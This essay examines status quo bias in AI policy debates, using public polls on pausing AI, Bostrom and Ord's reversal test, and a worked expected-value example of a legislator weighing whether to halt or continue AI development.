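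If the pollsters had used the institute's label in the question, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula would predict a rise from 5% to about 21%. That prediction extrapolates far from a result about investments, jobs and car colours, and "unregulated" might put people off more than "status quo" attracted them. A proper test would give one group a neutral question, tell a second that companies now develop AI with few legal limits, and remind a third that superhuman AI doesn't exist yet. Both descriptions of the present are true, so any difference between the second and third groups' answers would show the effect of the baseline.

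Other polls found similar majorities without calling anything the status quo. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% favoured a temporary pause until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Wording seems to make some difference. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated support for a pause on AI research at 51%, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov polls, and suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the gap. Support was well ahead of opposition in all of these polls.

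People also give lopsided answers when a poll asks directly about the burden of proof. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% said that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 12% disagreed. The preceding question in the published results was about whether people might use AI dangerously, for instance to develop weapons or blackmail someone, and this could have raised the 76% figure.

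People may not have a settled rule in mind. About 73% of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, but regulating it like software was also among the three most popular approaches, ahead of an immediate pause, which 64% supported. At least a third must have supported both, even though drug companies have to prove their products safe before selling them and most software companies don't.

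### Reversing the question

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check an argument for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad and that reducing it would also be bad, they should explain why the present amount can't be improved on. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they prefer it only because it is the present amount.

Bostrom and Ord considered people who oppose using safe genetic engineering to raise human intelligence. Hardly any of these people would want to lower it, so they seem to believe that humans are already exactly as intelligent as they should be. This would be a remarkable coincidence, because intelligence could take many values and only a few of them can be better than both slightly higher and slightly lower ones.

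AI development could also be faster or slower than it is. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought it was too fast, 2.5% thought it was too slow, and 30% thought the pace was fine. The reversal test challenges only those who thought the pace was fine. There may be fewer of them now, since TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a more recent poll in which 71% said AI was evolving too quickly.

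Suppose a senator opposes a law that would slow AI development by 10%. If he would welcome a subsidy that sped it up by 10%, he isn't attached to the status quo, and he can argue that faster is better. If he would oppose the subsidy as well, he has to explain why the present pace is right. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes this harder. If the senator also thought the old pace was right, he must believe that the best pace doubled just when the actual pace did. He would need to give a reason for that, such as China speeding up or safety research improving.

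Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* adds an outside shock. In their example, poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people use a permanent gene therapy to cancel the effect. Years later the poison disappears, which will make everyone more intelligent than they were at the start. Nobody would poison the water again to prevent this, which suggests that higher intelligence would have been an improvement all along.

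In a similar story about AI, an earthquake closes a chip factory in Taiwan, and a senator votes for permanent subsidies to keep AI development at its old pace. When the factory reopens, development will speed up unless he votes to cut the subsidies. If he would still keep them, he should admit that he prefers a faster pace. If he would cut them, he really does think the old pace was best, and he wasn't defending it only to avoid the disruption of changing course.

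The test also applies to campaigners. Many want to forbid more capable systems while keeping current ones, so they seem to treat today's level of capability as the best one. Supporters of a pause in 2023 treated a much lower level the same way. The campaigners' most plausible explanation is that the danger rises steeply at some unknown point above the present level. Pause supporters could have said the same in 2023, and the models companies have built since then haven't caused a catastrophe. That is some evidence that the dangerous level was further off than people feared, but it doesn't show that the next model will be safe.

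The test is less useful for a complete halt or a leap to superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord admit that it gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because the best value is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Amodei, for example, can want slower development and oppose stopping it without contradicting himself. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test works in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed one way to meet its burden of proof.

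### Reasons to favour what exists

A person can pass the reversal test by admitting that the present arrangement isn't ideal but arguing that changing it would be too expensive or disruptive. Bostrom and Ord's example is the United States' reluctance to adopt the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are better, but replacing every road sign and tool might not be worth it. A halt to AI development would also be disruptive, because it would leave data centres idle and put people out of work.

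Bostrom and Ord reply that such transition costs come once, while the benefits of a better arrangement last. People may also exaggerate these costs by counting their own reluctance to change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine running a consulting firm whose new landlord would cover its moving expenses. The students would pay extra rent worth about 10% of the total to move from an old building to a newer one, but they wanted a 22% discount to move from the newer building to the old one.

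Another reason to keep what exists is that if something has worked so far, people can reasonably expect it to go on working. This is a good argument for keeping the AI models people already use, but a poor one for keeping the present pace of development, at which models that nobody has used replace them every few months.

Competition between companies may not have found the best pace of AI development, because it rewards a company for selling its models and may not punish the company for risks that fall on everyone else. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about evolution. It probably did give humans hearts of roughly the right size, but it selects for having descendants, which isn't the same as living well.

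Irreversible harm is the strongest reason for caution. If a company delays a model that turns out to be safe, it can still release the model next year, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The risk of irreversible harm favours whichever course keeps more choices open, which may not be the existing one. The existing course is continued development, which critics fear will end in a takeover that no one can undo. A slowdown has irreversible effects too, since some patients will die waiting for treatments that it delays.

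Bostrom and Ord also point out that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because a change could turn out better than expected as well as worse. It favours staying put only when the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, and finding that out requires comparing them.

### Comparing the options

People who can compare the options directly may not need a presumption. Hahn and Oaksford distinguished the practical decisions made in law from discussions that only adjust belief, and they called it a "hasty transference" to extend the burden of proof from law to everyday argument.

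*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the transfer with Wigmore's example of everyday persuasion, in which A wants M to invest in his property and B advises against it. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable, so if he stays in doubt, B wins without having to say anything. A burden of proof exists here without a court, but it comes from the way M makes decisions. If M instead compared the likely return with what his money would earn in a bank, a 60% chance of a large profit might be enough. Hahn and Oaksford's distinction therefore helps with discussions, but a practical decision needs a burden of proof only if the person deciding treats one option as the default.

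An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that continuing AI development would bring a benefit of 30 units and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000. A legislator is 70% confident that continuing adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and 30% confident that it adds nothing. The expected added loss is

0.7 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.

This is 5 more than the benefit, so halting is slightly better. She gets the same answer whether she treats halting or continuing as the change.

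Now suppose her rule is to leave the default only if she is at least 75% confident that the alternative is better. If continuing does add the risk, its harm is 50 and its benefit is 30, so halting is better. She is 70% confident that halting is better, which isn't enough to leave a default of continuing, and her 30% confidence that continuing is better isn't enough to leave a default of halting.

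| Her rule | Continuing is the default | Halting is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better expected result | Halt | Halt |
| Leave the default only with 75% confidence | Continue | Halt |

Under the second rule, her decision depends entirely on which course she calls the default. The size of the possible loss doesn't affect it. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the expected loss would be 350 against a benefit of 30. But if continuing were the default, she would still continue, because she would still be only 70% confident.

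The direct comparison also has a threshold. She should halt if 50 times her confidence that continuing adds the risk is more than 30, so her confidence must be above 60%. This threshold depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, so relabeling the default doesn't change it.

The 75% rule has some merit, because her estimates are rough and a government that reversed its policy after every new report would do a lot of damage. But she can include the losses from reversing in the comparison. If stopping development would cause a loss of 10, halting is worth −10 and continuing is worth −5, so she should continue. The existing arrangement gets an advantage equal to the actual loss from changing it, and other people can check whether her figure is reasonable.

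A legislator who reasons this way still works in an institution that has defaults. If President Trump vetoed a bill to slow AI development, Congress could override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. Existing law would remain even if a clear majority, short of two-thirds, had compared the options and preferred the slowdown.

### Probabilities, values and options

People disagree just as much about the numbers used in this comparison. If the legislator thought that continuing would add 4 percentage points of risk instead of 5, the expected loss would be 28 and she should continue. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that accurately. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage,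 but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

The second estimate is 750,000 times smaller than the first. If the legislator used the first as the risk that continuing might add, it would lead her to halt, while using the second would make the expected loss practically zero. So wording can still affect her decision after she drops the presumption, by changing her probabilities instead of her default.

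People also disagree about the values. If the harm from a catastrophe includes all the future generations who would never live, 1,000 may be far too low. At 100,000, she should halt even if continuing adds only a 1 in 2,000 risk. But if she counts more of the people new medicines would save, she might raise the benefit of continuing from 30 to 60, and should then continue at the original risk.

Some people would object to the whole calculation because they believe companies have no right to endanger others without their consent, whatever the benefits. Bostrom and Ord leave room for such moral limits and apply their test only to consequences. Anyone who accepts such a limit has to defend it separately, since the calculation can't show whether it is right.

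The choice also depends on which options the legislator compares. If China carried on, an American halt might reduce the added risk by only 2 percentage points. It would then avoid an expected loss of 14 but give up a benefit of 30, so continuing would be better. A halt that China joined could still be the best choice, but the legislator would have to consider whether she could get one.

She might also add the option of a one-year pause, which loses 3 units but reveals whether continuing really adds to the risk. She would have a 70% chance of learning that it does, and would then halt, and a 30% chance of learning that it doesn't, and would then continue and gain 30. The pause has an expected value of 0.3 × 30 − 3 = 6, which is better than halting at 0 or continuing at −5. Its value depends on what researchers could learn in a year. If they learned nothing, she would have lost 3 units and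 would still prefer to halt.
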